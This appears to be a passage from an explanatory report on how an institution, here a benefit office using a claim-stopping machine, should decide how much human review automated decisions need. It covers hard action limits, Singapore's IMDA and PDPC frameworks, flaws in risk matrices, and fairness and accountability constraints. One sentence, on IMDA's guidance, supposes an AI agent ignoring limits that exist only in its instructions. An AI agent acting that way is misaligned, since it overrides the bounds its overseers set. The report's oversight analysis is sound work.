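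Setting a hard limit requires less knowledge. The machine normally stops about 454 claims a month, so the office could block it from stopping more than 600 until someone had investigated. The limit would almost never apply in an ordinary month, and it would cap the cost of wrongful stops at 960,000 euros however likely the fault was. It would not catch a fault that stopped the usual number of claims but chose the wrong ones.

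Some companies set such limits by type of action. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's media and technology regulator, describes how the software company Dayos handles internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request by how severe a mistake would be, whether the action could be undone and whether a person could realistically check it. An AI agent completes, without an engineer, the 60 percent of requests that are easiest to reverse, such as password resets. It needs an engineer's approval for another 30 percent and may not touch the last 10 percent, which include security changes. The scores don't account for how often the agent errs, which is reasonable where nobody has enough data to know. IMDA also advises companies to enforce limits by blocking access, because an agent may ignore a limit that exists only in its instructions.

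### Risk grids

Official guidance often replaces the expected-cost sum with a grid that has the probability of harm on one axis and its severity on the other. The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, from Singapore's data protection regulator (PDPC), uses a four-cell grid to help organisations decide how much human involvement a decision needs. The options are that a person must approve each decision, supervises and can take over, or has no part in it. In the framework's example, an online shop that recommends food products needs no human involvement, however common bad recommendations are, because they do little harm. Computer Weekly reports that DBS Bank considered the grid for its anti-money-laundering system and chose supervision.

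Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, proved that risk matrices can rank risks in the wrong order. Suppose a matrix divides probabilities at 50 percent and losses at 5,000 euros. It rates a harm as low risk if both are below these values, high if both are above them, and medium otherwise. A 65 percent chance of losing 1,000 euros is then a medium risk, with an expected loss of 650 euros. A 37.5 percent chance of losing 3,750 euros is a low risk, although its expected loss is 1,406 euros.

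The grid can rank risks in the wrong order systematically. Both harms lie on a line where the probability falls by 10 percentage points for every extra 1,000 euros of loss. On that line, every risk rated medium has an expected loss below 1,250 euros, and every risk rated low has an expected loss above that amount, so an office that followed the grid would do worse than one that guessed. According to Cox, this can happen when more severe harms are less frequent, which is common because organisations work hardest to prevent serious harms.

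Redrawing the cells can't fully solve the problem. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) gives a geometrical reason. Harms with equal expected losses lie on a downward-sloping curve, while the edges of the cells are horizontal and vertical. If a top-rated cell shares an edge with a bottom-rated one, some curve crosses both. Points just above the curve in the bottom-rated cell then have higher expected losses than points just below it in the top-rated cell. A consistent grid therefore needs at least one rating between the top and bottom. Cox added two more conditions, including that a small increase in probability and severity should never move a harm straight from the bottom rating to the top one. No four-cell grid can meet all the conditions, and a three-by-three grid can do so in only one way, which gives the bottom rating to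 everything in the lowest probability row. Because that row includes the most severe harms, the grid is of little use for rare disasters.

Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested the problem on 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit. The more severe infections were much rarer, as Cox's argument requires, yet no infection that the grid rated medium risk had lower expected harm than one it rated low. They produced such an error only by adding invented infections that followed the same trend. However, infections rated low risk differed a thousandfold in expected harm. They recommend using grids to inform decisions but not to make them.

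A grid can still be a sensible first step for an institution with no figures. PDPC lists other factors to consider, including whether the harm is reversible and whether people can obtain redress. But the grid leaves out the number of cases and how much a reviewer would improve the decisions. An institution that has estimates of both should calculate the expected cost.

### Constraints and prices

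An office can price equal treatment between groups, a right to reasons and having someone accountable for a decision by adding a cost to each arrangement that falls short. It can instead treat them as constraints, ruling out those arrangements and choosing the remaining one with the lowest expected cost.

One argument for constraints is that adding up losses lets the office offset one person's loss with another's gain, although nobody experiences both. A claimant who asks why the payments stopped still has a complaint even if costs across 10,000 claims are low. The philosopher Robert Nozick used the term "side constraints" for limits that hold whatever the total. Constraints are also easier to check. A court can see whether a letter gave reasons, but it can't easily check whether an office valued those reasons at 30 euros or 300, and an office that sets this value itself has an incentive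 to set it low.

Those who favour pricing can reply that constraints use up resources that others need. Time spent writing explanations, for example, can't be spent reading appeals. A constraint that must hold whatever the consequences also amounts to assigning an infinite cost to any violation, which almost nobody would accept. No one would suspend all benefits until two groups had exactly equal error rates. *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems* (Charusaie and Samadi, 2024) gives each constraint on a deferral rule a tolerance, such as the largest permitted gap between groups. Whoever sets the tolerance has to decide how much inequality is worth accepting.

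The benefit office can at least calculate what each constraint costs. For the cost of equal treatment, suppose people with irregular wages file a fifth of valid claims and a fifth of fraudulent ones. The machine wrongly stops 6 percent of their valid claims and 2.25 percent of everyone else's. The office can close the gap by having the reviewer check a random 63 percent of the flagged claims from people with irregular wages. The table compares each constraint with using the machine alone.

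| Constraint | How the office meets it | Change in the office's monthly cost (euros) | Change including claimants' losses (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rates of wrongful stops | Reviewer checks 63% of flags in the worse-off group | +6,700 | −103,600 |
| Reasons | A person spends 20 euros' worth of time explaining each of 454 stops | +9,100 | +9,100 |
| Someone who can answer | A person must approve every stop | +76,000 | −360,600 |

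Two of the constraints save money once the office counts claimants' losses. An office that already counted them would have chosen the check on flagged claims anyway, and requiring a person's approval would cost it nothing extra. Only the right to reasons raises both totals, because the table assigns no value to explanations themselves. If explanations helped claimants appeal successfully, the corrected mistakes would offset some of that cost.

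A constraint can also be met in ways that defeat its purpose. The office could equalise the error rates by wrongly stopping 6 percent of everyone's valid claims, which would add 294 wrongful stops and help nobody. It could meet the approval requirement with a reviewer who confirms every flag, which would cost 9,080 euros a month and change no decision. IMDA suggests monitoring how often reviewers override the machine and how long they take. It also accepts that people can't continuously oversee everything AI agents do at scale, and recommends requiring approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions.

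Constraints can also conflict with each other. Charusaie and Samadi prove that finding the best fixed deferral rule within a review budget can be computationally intractable, and that letting the rule randomise makes the problem manageable. The office's plan for equal treatment also selects at random, leaving 37 percent of flagged claimants in the worse-off group without a review. The right to reasons is hard to honour for those claimants, because only a random draw explains why they got no review. Reviewing all the group's flagged claims would avoid the lottery but cost the office about 3,900 euros more a month.

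Pricing a person's approval and making it a constraint can lead to the same arrangement at first but different ones when costs change. Requiring approval costs the office 76,000 euros a month, or about 167 euros for each of the 454 claims that the machine would have stopped alone. An office that valued approval at 200 euros per claim would therefore choose it without a constraint. If the cost of a review rose from 20 to 100 euros, approval would cost about 247 euros per claim, and that office would let the machine stop claims alone. An office that had made approval a constraint would still require it.
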